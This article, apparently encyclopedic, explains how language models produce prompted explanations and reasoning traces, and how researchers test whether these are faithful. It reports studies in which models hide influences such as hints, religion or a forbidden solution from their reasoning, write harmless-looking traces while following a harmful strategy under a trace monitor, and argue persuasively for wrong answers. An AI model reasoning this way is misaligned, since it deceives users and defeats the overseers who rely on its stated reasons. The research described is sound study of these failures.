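# Written explanations from large language models: how prompts produce them and how they differ from reasoning traces

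## What counts as an explanation from a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far, the software around it picks one as the next token, and the model runs again with that token added. A chatbot writes everything this way. When a user asks why the model answered as it did, the model continues the text with an explanation in ordinary language. That explanation may not give the real reasons for the answer, and researchers have had to design experiments to find out whether it does.

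In this research, a "prediction" is the model's answer to a question or a classification task, and it need not concern the future. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an audit of racial bias in mortgage decisions, gives a minimal example. The software blocks every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, and the decision is whichever has the higher score. The gap between the two scores serves as a measure of confidence. A model run this way gives a decision without reasons, which would require more tokens or another procedure.

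In an invented example, a bank gives a model a loan application and asks for a one-word decision. The applicant wants $20,000 and earns $52,000 a year. Debt repayments take 43% of her monthly income, and she has never missed a payment. In a free-text box, she mentions that she sings in a church choir. The model answers "Decline". A bank employee who wants to know why might receive any of four things.

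| | Who or what produces it | When | From what information | For which reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted explanation | The model that gives the answer | After the answer, or before it if the prompt asks for reasons first | The application, the instructions and whatever the model has written so far | The person who asked |
| Reasoning trace | The model that gives the answer | Before the answer | The application, the instructions and the trace so far | No human reader in the first place; the answer is conditioned on it |
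| Displayed summary | Often a different model | During or after the writing of the trace | The trace | The user or developer of a product |
| Feature attribution | A separate procedure | After the answer | The application and, in many methods, the model's answers to altered copies of it | An analyst or auditor |

The prompted explanation might be one sentence, such as "The applicant's debts take too large a share of her income." The reasoning trace might run to several hundred tokens, with a calculation of the monthly repayment, a remark on the clean payment record, one or two changes of direction, and the refusal. A displayed summary would shorten the trace to a couple of lines. The feature attribution consists only of numbers, say +0.40 for the debt ratio, +0.15 for the choir, +0.05 for the income and −0.20 for the payment record, where a positive number means a push towards refusal.

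People easily mistake a summary for the trace itself, because products show it where they would expect the trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the visible "thinking" text from its Claude models is always a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw trace. Newer Claude models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also withholds the text of its models' reasoning tokens from developers, though it charges them for the tokens.

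Feature attributions are even less like written explanations. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on language models in mobile networks, draws the contrast with LIME and SHAP, two common attribution methods (SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit). Both methods justify a prediction after it has been made, so the result may not match the mechanism that produced the prediction. The numbers may therefore be inaccurate, but they come from a procedure that someone can inspect and repeat.

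The rows of the table overlap. Suppose the bank's prompt asks for reasons and then a decision, an order known as explain-then-predict. The reasons are a prompted explanation, because the bank asked for them, and also a reasoning trace, because the decision is conditioned on them. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) accordingly classes chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as explain-then-predict.

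Published terms overlap even more. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses "self-explanation" for chains of thought, for statements about what would have changed the answer, and for a model's own list of the words that mattered. In one of its examples, a model classifies the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and picks out "boring" as the important word. Nothing has measured that word's effect on the classification, although the output looks like a feature attribution. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) also counts chains of thought among self-explanations. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests the explanations that models address to users and checks reasoning traces separately. Because usage varies, anyone comparing results across papers has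 to check whether the text came before or after the answer.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility and faithfulness are two different ways an explanation can be good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Much later work uses these definitions.

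"Her debts take too large a share of her income" is a highly plausible explanation for refusing a loan, since human loan officers give that reason every day. It is faithful only if the debt ratio in fact moved the model towards refusal. If the model refused because the applicant sings in a church choir, the explanation is just as convincing but unfaithful. A model might instead write that it declined the loan because of the choir. Nobody at the bank would accept that as a reason, yet it could be perfectly accurate, and an auditor would much rather have it than a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. An explanation can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

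Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The judge may then act on grounds that had nothing to do with the prediction. Similarly, a loan officer who passes the model's sentence about debt on to the applicant may be giving a reason that had nothing to do with the model's output.

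Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that colours the supposedly important words in a text. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking colouring and do better at their task, even though the colouring never shows how the model reached its answer.

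Agarwal and colleagues attribute language models' tendency to give plausible explanations more or less by default to their training. Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens of human writing, which favours human-sounding answers, and then adjust it towards responses that human raters prefer, which favours coherent ones. Neither step, as they describe it, compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a faithful one. A model trained this way could still give accurate reasons much of the time.

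The useful question is how often explanations match the model's process. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what went on in the model, so a determined critic will always find some input where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree. An explanation method might be faithful enough for one model, task, or range of inputs but not for another. For instance, a bank might find that its model's explanations are faithful for applicants with very high debts but not for borderline applicants, where a small detail can change the decision.

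### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

The word "faithful" still covers two questions, which Siegel and colleagues distinguished in 2024. Explanatory faithfulness is about whether the text reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness is about whether the answer depended on the text, so that a different text would have led to a different answer. Their 2024 paper introduces causal faithfulness as a requirement added to explanatory faithfulness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a 2025 follow-up by Siegel, Heess and colleagues, treats the two as separate questions. This is easier to work with because a text can be faithful in one sense but not the other.

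Only text that comes before the answer can be causally faithful, and a little notation makes the reason plain. Write x for the application, t for the text of reasons and y for the decision. When the reasons come first, the probability of the whole output factors, as *CRAFT* has it, into

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t).

The decision's own term, p(y | x, t), contains t, so the wording of the reasons can affect the decision. When the decision comes first (predict-then-explain), the same rule of probability gives

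p(y, t | x) = p(y | x) × p(t | x, y).

When the model writes its decision before its reasons, the decision's probability is not conditioned on the reasons. The reasons depend on the decision, and editing them cannot change it. Even when the reasons come first, the decision may not depend on them, since a model might give "Decline" the same probability whatever text precedes it.

Suppose the model declines the loan and then writes that the debt ratio was too high. The bank reruns the application many times with small changes and finds that lowering the debt ratio turns the refusal into an approval, while removing the choir from the application makes no difference. As far as these changes can show, the explanation describes the grounds for the refusal correctly. It has explanatory faithfulness, but it lacks causal faithfulness because the model wrote it after making the decision.

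In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that were meant to differ in a single attribute. In one pair, the financial details were identical and the only change was a sentence on the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one application and approved the other, and its written reasoning cited religion as a factor in neither case. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable problem when rejecting one application and as outweighed by good credit when approving the other.

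One flipped pair proves little, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. The results over 2,500 applications are stronger evidence. The model approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than the version with a majority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, without judging whether it is unfair. But someone reading the model's reasoning would rarely have learned that religion made a difference.

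The experiment does not show whether the decisions depended on the written reasoning, because the researchers altered the applications and left the reasoning alone. Suppose the decisions did depend on it, so that replacing "insurmountable" with "manageable" would have produced an approval. The text would then be causally faithful, but it would still fall short on explanatory faithfulness because it left out the sentence that had influenced the reasoning. It would not be entirely false, since the debt ratio may well have affected the decision too, even though the omitted sentence changed the outcome.

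Siegel and colleagues note that a model might come to use words in unusual senses, through drift or because training pushed it to hide information in the text. Its answers would depend on that text, but a human who read the words in their usual sense would be misled. Siegel and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure whether answers depend on the written reasoning separately from whether that reasoning describes the model's process accurately, even when the reasoning clearly affects the answers.

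### From collected explanations to explanations on request

People wrote the first explanations in this line of research. In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which added human-written reasons to an existing collection of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One pair is "A man in a wetsuit is surfing up and over a wave" and "A man is surfing over a wave". Its label is "entailment", and the human-written reason is that a man surfing would do so over a wave. Siegel and colleagues credit the same work with the terms predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict.

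Researchers then fine-tuned models on such data, continuing the training of an existing model until it produced a label and a reason in the annotators' style. Each new task required many human explanations. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, cut the requirement to 48 training examples per task, with outputs in the form "[answer] because [explanation]". They also tried GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. For items that the model had answered correctly, human raters judged on a four-step scale from "no" to "yes" whether the explanation justified the answer. GPT-3's explanations averaged 51% and the human-written ones 76%. Both figures measure plausibility, and raters did not always find the human-written explanations convincing.

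By 2024, the examples could go in the prompt. Siegel and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 models 20 worked examples with human explanations before each new question, with no further training. They later noted a weakness in the whole approach, which is that if people and models solve a task differently, a model that imitates human explanations may produce text that reveals little about how the model works. The remark about surfing and waves is an annotator's reason. A model that has learned to write such sentences may have chosen "entailment" for a different reason, perhaps just because the two sentences share so many words.

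Reasoning traces have a different origin. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting became popular from 2022 because it improved answers. Developers then trained models on traces that had ended in correct answers, and later used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to favour traces with successful outcomes. Because both methods selected traces by their results, a trace could be rewarded even if it did not accurately record how the model reached the answer.

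Current models explain their answers when asked, without human explanations to copy. Siegel and colleagues studied 41 models trained to follow instructions and 34 that had only the initial training on text. Mayne and colleagues later studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They had each model answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave, and explain its answers. They randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first.

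## How a prompt produces an explanation

The bank's software sends the model one block of text containing the instructions followed by the loan application. Suppose the instructions ask for "Approve" or "Decline" and then one sentence of explanation. As before, x is the input and y is the answer, and e is the explanation. Here x includes the instructions, so rewording them changes x.

With this predict-then-explain prompt, the model first computes probabilities for the answer, say 0.7 for "Decline" and 0.3 for "Approve". The software draws one of the two in those proportions and adds it to the text. The model then continues from x and y together, token by token, until the sentence is complete. In the notation of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, the explanation is a sequence of m tokens that depends on both the input and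 the answer. With ~ for "drawn from", the two steps are

y ~ P(y | x)

e ~ P(e | x, y) = P(e₁ | x, y) × P(e₂ | x, y, e₁) × … × P(eₘ | x, y, e₁, …, eₘ₋₁).

An explain-then-predict prompt swaps them:

e ~ P(e | x)

y ~ P(y | x, e).

The thesis also describes systems that learn to produce answers and explanations together. A chatbot uses one network for both, so the order in which the prompt requests them determines which can influence the other. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) treats predict-then-explain as the normal way to obtain a self-explanation. A bank employee can also ask for the reasons after receiving the answer, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

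| Arrangement | Text before the model when it writes the answer | Text before the model when it writes the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | Instructions, application | Instructions, application, "Decline" |
| Explain-then-predict | Instructions, application, finished explanation | Instructions, application |
| Reasons in a later turn | Instructions, application | Instructions, application, "Decline", the employee's question |
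| Reasons in a fresh context | Instructions, application | Whatever the employee pastes into the new conversation |

### What the explanation has to go on

When the decision comes before the explanation, the explanation only has to be a likely continuation of the application followed by "Decline". A sentence about debt is very likely there, whether or not debt caused the refusal. No term in P(e | x, y) compares the explanation with the computation that produced y.

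Three times in ten, the software randomly draws "Approve" for the same applicant, and the model then explains an approval, perhaps by citing her clean payment record. A full account would include the fact that refusal was more likely and that the software drew "Approve" by chance. The explanation will rarely include this, because the text contains the word "Approve" but no record of the draw.

An explanation written after the answer can still be accurate. The same network processes the same application in both steps, and it can still use its internal results for earlier tokens when it writes later ones. If the debt ratio pushed the model towards "Decline", it may also push the model towards the word "debt" in the next sentence, although the prompt does not require the explanation to match what influenced the answer.

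*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) isolates the dependence on y with a guessing game. The researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. At this point every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, but the models' later answers were spread over the ten options, so no particular choice existed yet. Once a model had produced a choice, its later preference followed that choice in about 99% of continuations, and its explanations followed it too. In a control condition, the researchers wrote a choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, and the model gave the supplied reason. The models could therefore report a reason that was in the text, but they also produced reasons for a randomly drawn choice. The game is an extreme case because there are no grounds for preferring one number to another. A loan application does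 contain grounds for a decision, so an explanation of that decision is more likely to name them.

When the employee asks for an explanation in a later turn, the question becomes part of the text that shapes it. "Why did you decline her?" and "Why did you decline someone who has never missed a payment?" will tend to produce different reasons. In a fresh context, the model works only from what the employee supplies, so a different model could do the same job. If the employee pastes in the application and the word "Decline" but leaves out the bank's lending rules, the explanation can include those rules only if the model happens to guess them.

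A model can treat an answer differently depending on whether the prompt attributes it to that model or to another one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question twice and could see their first answer the second time. They tended to stick to it when the prompt presented it as their own, but this tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another language model of similar size. The experiment measured answers, not explanations, but a request to explain "your decision" also presents the answer as the model's own.

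In the explain-then-predict order, the explanation has no answer to defend, though the model may already lean one way from reading the application. The explanation then becomes part of the evidence for the answer, and the chance of a refusal is an average over all the explanations the model might have written:

P(Decline) = Σₑ P(e | x) × P(Decline | x, e).

Suppose the model writes about debt 80% of the time and then declines with probability 0.95. The other 20% of the time, it writes about the payment record and declines with probability 0.10. The overall refusal rate is 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78, yet in any single run the model looks nearly certain. Siegel and colleagues observed this effect in their 2025 follow-up, where models gave more confident answers when the explanation came first. A bank that reads the answer's probability as the model's confidence would overlook the uncertainty about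 which explanation the model would write. Whether explaining first also makes explanations more faithful is a separate question.

### Examples, roles, length and form

Whoever writes the prompt also decides whether to include worked examples. When language models were smaller, they needed examples. Marasović and colleagues, who cut the requirement to 48 examples per task, also established a standard test, the Few Explanations Benchmark. It has four tasks: judging how two sentences relate, answering commonsense questions with five options, picking the more nonsensical of two sentences, and classifying posts as offensive or not. The researchers trained the models further on examples written as prompts, and found that the format mattered a great deal. On the sentence-pair task, one small model reached 40.7% accuracy when the prompt gave the two sentences without labels, against 33.3% for random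 guessing. Adding the labels "premise:" and "hypothesis:" raised accuracy to 75.0%, but also listing the possible answers lowered it to 69.3%.

The benchmark automatically scored explanations by their similarity to human-written references, and gave zero whenever the answer was wrong. The reference for every inoffensive post was the same sentence, saying that the post implied nothing offensive, so a model could reproduce it from the label alone. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, later improved results on the benchmark by having a model explain new items and training on the most plausible explanations, meaning those that other models judged to support the answer. Accuracy rose by 3.4 to 5.1 points and the explanation score by 3.0 to 5.8.

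Current models can produce an explanation without being shown examples, and researchers now study whether explained examples improve the models' answers. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared three sources of explanations for the examples in a prompt: human annotators, the model under test, and a separate language model. They tested four models on six benchmarks, using examples that the tested model had initially answered incorrectly. On classification tasks, explained examples often led to higher accuracy than examples without explanations. Explanations from the separate model could compete with human ones, while results with the tested model's own explanations depended more on which examples the researchers chose. On mathematics, results varied by model and by the source of the explanations.

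Dhaini and colleagues also selected examples by how faithful the model's own explanations were. This produced only small average gains, and their two measures of faithfulness often led to different selections. An explanation can evidently be useful in a prompt without accurately describing anything the model did. Most of the self-generated explanations could hardly have described what the model did, because it had answered those items wrongly and the researchers then had it write new explanations for the correct answer. On average, these new explanations worked better than the ones it had given for its wrong answers.

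Examples in the prompt help the bank but also carry a risk. If the prompt includes three past refusals, each explained by a high debt ratio, the model is more likely to write about debt for the fourth applicant, regardless of what drove the decision.

Many prompts also assign the model a role. Mayne and colleagues tested whether the role affects how informative the explanations are, using Qwen3-32B on three datasets. For heart disease, the prompt called the model a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. The roles for breast cancer ranged from doctor to breast oncologist, and the income prompts ranged from a generic census analysis task to the role of labour economist. The researchers kept the answer format and other instructions the same, and measured how much the explanations helped other models predict Qwen's answers to similar cases, as a percentage of the greatest possible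 improvement.

| Role framing | Predictive value of the explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 27.4% | 23.7 to 30.8 |
| Professional | 29.9% | 26.4 to 33.4 |
| Specialist | 26.3% | 22.8 to 29.7 |

The intervals overlap heavily, so the test found no reliable effect of the role. It could have missed a difference of a few points, and it covered only one model and one kind of rewording. Still, it suggests that calling the model a senior credit officer will not by itself make its reasons much more informative. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether an automated search over prompts could find wording that does.

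Length has a more direct effect, since a single sentence has room for perhaps one or two reasons. Siegel and colleagues gave each instruction-trained model 20 combinations of prompt settings, which included asking for "concise" or "comprehensive" explanations. A comprehensive explanation of the loan decision is more likely to mention the choir, whether or not it affected the decision. In the extreme case, a model could repeat the whole application as its explanation, which would include every real reason without showing which details those were.

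The prompt can also set the form. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) concerns the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Its prompts ask for a structured reply with a yes or no, a numerical score for each part of the input, and an example of a change that would alter the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asks for the smallest such change. Applied to the loan, the three common forms might come out as follows:

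- free text: "The applicant's debts take too large a share of her income";
- a scored list: debt ratio 0.7, income 0.2, payment record 0.1;
- a minimal edit: "With debt repayments at 35% of income, the answer would have been Approve."

The model generated the scores in the list as text, without any measurement. But the bank can test the minimal edit by changing the debt ratio to 35% and running the application again.

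### When asking for reasons changes the answer

A request for an explanation is part of the prompt, so it can affect the answer as well as the explanation. This is obvious when the explanation comes first. It can also happen when the answer comes first, because the model reads the request before it writes the answer.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured the effect of requesting an explanation on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and 38 models. Half the prompts ended with the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." and the rest did not. The sentence raised the probability of a correct answer by 6.2 percentage points. The intervention was weaker than it appears, because models explained their answers in 58.3% of cases without the request and 92.8% with it. If the whole gain came from the additional 34.5% of responses, explaining improved accuracy in those cases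 by about 18 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the request may also have lengthened explanations that the models would have written anyway. The added sentence did not specify whether the explanation should come before the answer. On problems like these, a model that writes out its working first can use it to reach the answer.

Opinions and preferences change too, and no correct answer exists to show whether the change is an improvement. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had models answer a survey on affordable housing in the role of American residents. Three models answered matched prompts in three formats: choice only, choice followed by a brief explanation, and explanation followed by choice. With the explanation first, their answers differed from the choice-only answers in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons, depending on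 the model. Some of these differences are due to chance, because the software drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities, so two choice-only runs would sometimes have differed too.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. Asking for one sentence moved most conversational models closer to choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of this shift. But both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from the payoff-maximising choices. More than half of the models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed their choices. One likely reason is that such models work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't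 ask them to. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles and did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it.

Adding an explanation request to a system already in use can therefore change its decisions. If the bank tested its model with one-word answers and later adds "explain your decision" to the prompt, it is using a different decision procedure from the one it tested, and its approval rate may shift. The bank can avoid this by asking for the explanation in a later turn, after the model has given its decision.

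### Justifying an answer fixed in advance

Suppose a manager at the bank declined the loan, and the employee asks the model to write the reason to include in the letter. The model generates the explanation from the application and the word "Decline", sampling from P(e | x, y) just as it would if it had made the decision itself. The letter may sound the same, but no computation in the model produced this refusal, so the explanation can't describe one, and the model has no access to the manager's reasons.

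Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, studied what happens when the supplied answer is wrong. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they picked a "second-best answer", slightly worse than the correct one, and told models to convince an audience that it was definitely right. Human raters scored how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Ajwani and colleagues call this effect "adversarial helpfulness".

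All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The explainers are hard to compare with one another because their starting scores differed considerably, even though raters gave those scores before reading any explanation. The choice of second-best answers also made the task easier. The researchers excluded questions where a wrong answer would contradict given facts. On sentence pairs, they asked models to argue only for "neutral", because they found it almost impossible to argue logically that an entailment was a contradiction or the reverse.

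In one sentence pair, for example, the first sentence describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The second follows from the first. GPT-4, instructed to defend "neutral", argued that the second sentence was accurate but not comprehensive because it left out the clothes and the path. Those observations are true, but the argument replaces the question of whether the sentence follows with the question of whether it is complete. Ajwani and colleagues used another model to classify persuasion strategies, and it found this kind of reframing in over 90% of the explanations for sentence pairs. It found selective use of evidence in 67% to 79% of the explanations for commonsense questions. The researchers did not count these strategies in explanations of correct answers,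 where they expect to find them too.

Ajwani and colleagues also left open whether an empty explanation would have persuaded people just as well. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this with AI models as the judges. Plausible explanations made 14 judges less likely to reject wrong answers, and less likely to reject correct ones by a similar amount (10.7 percentage points in the plain condition). The judges had become more willing to accept answers in general, with the effect concentrated in open-source models. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers. At least for these judges, an explanation had to offer some support for the particular answer to persuade them.

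Asking a model to convince an audience is very different from asking it "why?", and when models choose their own answers, a plausible explanation is some evidence that the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues found on all four tasks of the Few Explanations Benchmark that explanations people judged plausible came with correct answers much more often than implausible ones did. Among the exceptions was a question about a man who needed to catch a flight but had stayed in an object made for humans to relax in. The model answered "couch", explaining that a couch is such an object, but the expected answer was "bed".

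Newer models showed the same weakness on Akimitsu's economics problems, even without pressure to persuade. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem reduced the share of correct explanations from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share of responses in which the final answer followed from the explanation fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 84.6%, so a reader who checked just whether the reasons supported the answer would have missed almost all of the decline in correctness.

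Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking for reasons in favour of several answers. The loan officer could request the best case for approval and the best case for refusal. If both are convincing, the model's ability to defend its refusal is weak evidence that refusal was right. The two cases give the officer considerations that a single justification would have left out, though they don't identify what the original decision was based on.

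Training on human preferences encourages some of the same qualities as instructing a model to be convincing. Commonly, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score responses as human raters would, and then train the language model to earn high scores. The reward model's only input is the text of the prompt and the response, so it can mark down an explanation for being false only if something in that text indicates that it is.

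*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tested the consequences by placing the solution to a problem in the prompt as a protected resource and asking the model to solve the problem. Models did better with the solution present, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned it. Using a reward model to guide the responses widened this gap between using the solution and mentioning it. The incentive is to use the solution without mentioning it, because the response then looks like a correct answer reached honestly rather than a broken rule.

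Developers do more than preference training after a model's initial training, and the combined effect may differ from that of preference training alone. Mayne and colleagues examined successive versions of Olmo 3, an openly released model, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during this later training.

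## How a reasoning trace is produced and what it does

A model writes a reasoning trace token by token, like any other text. Traces differ from explanations in how developers train models to write them and in their role in producing the answer.

### Prompted traces and trained traces

The simplest way to get a reasoning trace is to add "let's think step by step" to a question or put a few worked solutions in the prompt. The model then continues in that style. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so another user who asks for only the answer will usually get just that.

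Reasoning models write a trace whether or not the prompt asks for it, because their developers trained them to. In a common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks each final answer against the known solution. If two of eight attempts at an arithmetic problem end in the right number, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, for an average of 0.25. A widely used variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43. The correct attempts get a score of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

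All the tokens in an attempt share its score, so a trace with a false step in the middle is reinforced as much as one without errors if the final answer is right. Over many problems, this favours traces that help the model reach correct answers, whether or not they describe how it got there.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, built a training task in which this becomes a problem. Each arithmetic question came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, which was right three times in four. A model could earn most of the reward by copying the guess, whatever its trace contained. They then changed the training step to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer. In one version, the answer tokens could not draw on the prompt while the software computed the update, so the model had to learn to answer from the trace. Across arithmetic, code repair and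 general mathematics, such changes made the models' shortcuts more visible in their traces. The models were fairly small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Developers train user-facing text and reasoning traces for different purposes. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer has to present a solution to a reader, while the trace only has to help produce that answer. An explanation prompted after the answer is also user-facing text, so preference training pushes it towards wording that raters like, while training shapes the trace mainly to be effective in producing the answer.

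A developer could also reward traces for looking good, but this can make them misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the trace. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out a harmful strategy.

### The trace as working state

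If training does not make the trace a description of the model's reasoning, what does the trace do? Levy and colleagues propose that it works as the state of a computation, meaning the information that one step hands to the next. Write S(0) for the user's input and M for a single run of the model, which takes in a sequence of tokens and returns one more. Then

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where ⊕ means "with this token added at the end". M also involves a random draw, which the formula can accommodate by treating the random seed as part of the input.

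Only the tokens carry information from one run to the next. The software saves many of the model's internal results to avoid repeating work, but the model could recompute them all from the same tokens. This is why the models in the guessing game described earlier had no secret number until they wrote one down.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results, do several calculations in their head for each word, and perhaps use private abbreviations. Someone outside the room could easily misread the board.

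A single run of a model passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do one after another. Writing down a result lets the next run start from there. In the loan example, a trace might state that the applicant's debts cost her $1,863 a month (43% of $52,000, divided by twelve). The model can then use that figure when producing later tokens without recalculating it.

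The Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems, show why such intermediate results need not explain the answer. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, multiply the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-to-last and so on, then add up the products. The sixth is

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42.

A program could write a sequence of numbers by running once per number and reading only the numbers already written. To produce 42, it multiplies and adds 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, so changing any of them would change the result. Yet someone who saw only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42" would not learn about these operations.

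The list does not even determine which method the program used. Another rule gives the same sequence by multiplying the latest number by a fraction that depends on its position, so a program following it would not use the earlier numbers. For example, 14 × 18/6 is also 42. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that works out two numbers per run and writes only the second, so its list would be just 1, 5, 42.

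The symbols may not mean what they appear to mean, either. Suppose the program adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it. The page would show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well. Similarly, a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could have a function in the model's computation that differs from its English meaning.

These examples show only what is possible, and a real trace may still mean roughly what it seems to mean. Models learned to write from human text, and a calculation in ordinary numerals is useful to a model for the same reason it is useful to a person. But some experiments show that a trace's benefit does not depend entirely on its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite work in which adding meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly when the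 models had been trained to use the tokens. They also cite work in which models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. At least part of the benefit can therefore come from the computation that extra tokens allow.

### Influences missing from the trace

Researchers often test traces by adding something to the prompt that will sway the answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) made this approach well known. In one test, they reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice questions so the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for a new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks, and according to Barez and colleagues, the traces never gave the ordering as a reason.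 The traces instead contained arguments for the wrong answers.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

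In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. Young left one hint, a reordering of the options, out of this analysis because it changed few answers and added no text that a trace could mention. The other five hints changed 10,276 answers.

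The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint and the method of judging. In the second method, Young counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain phrases, and had a panel of three models judge the rest.

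| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
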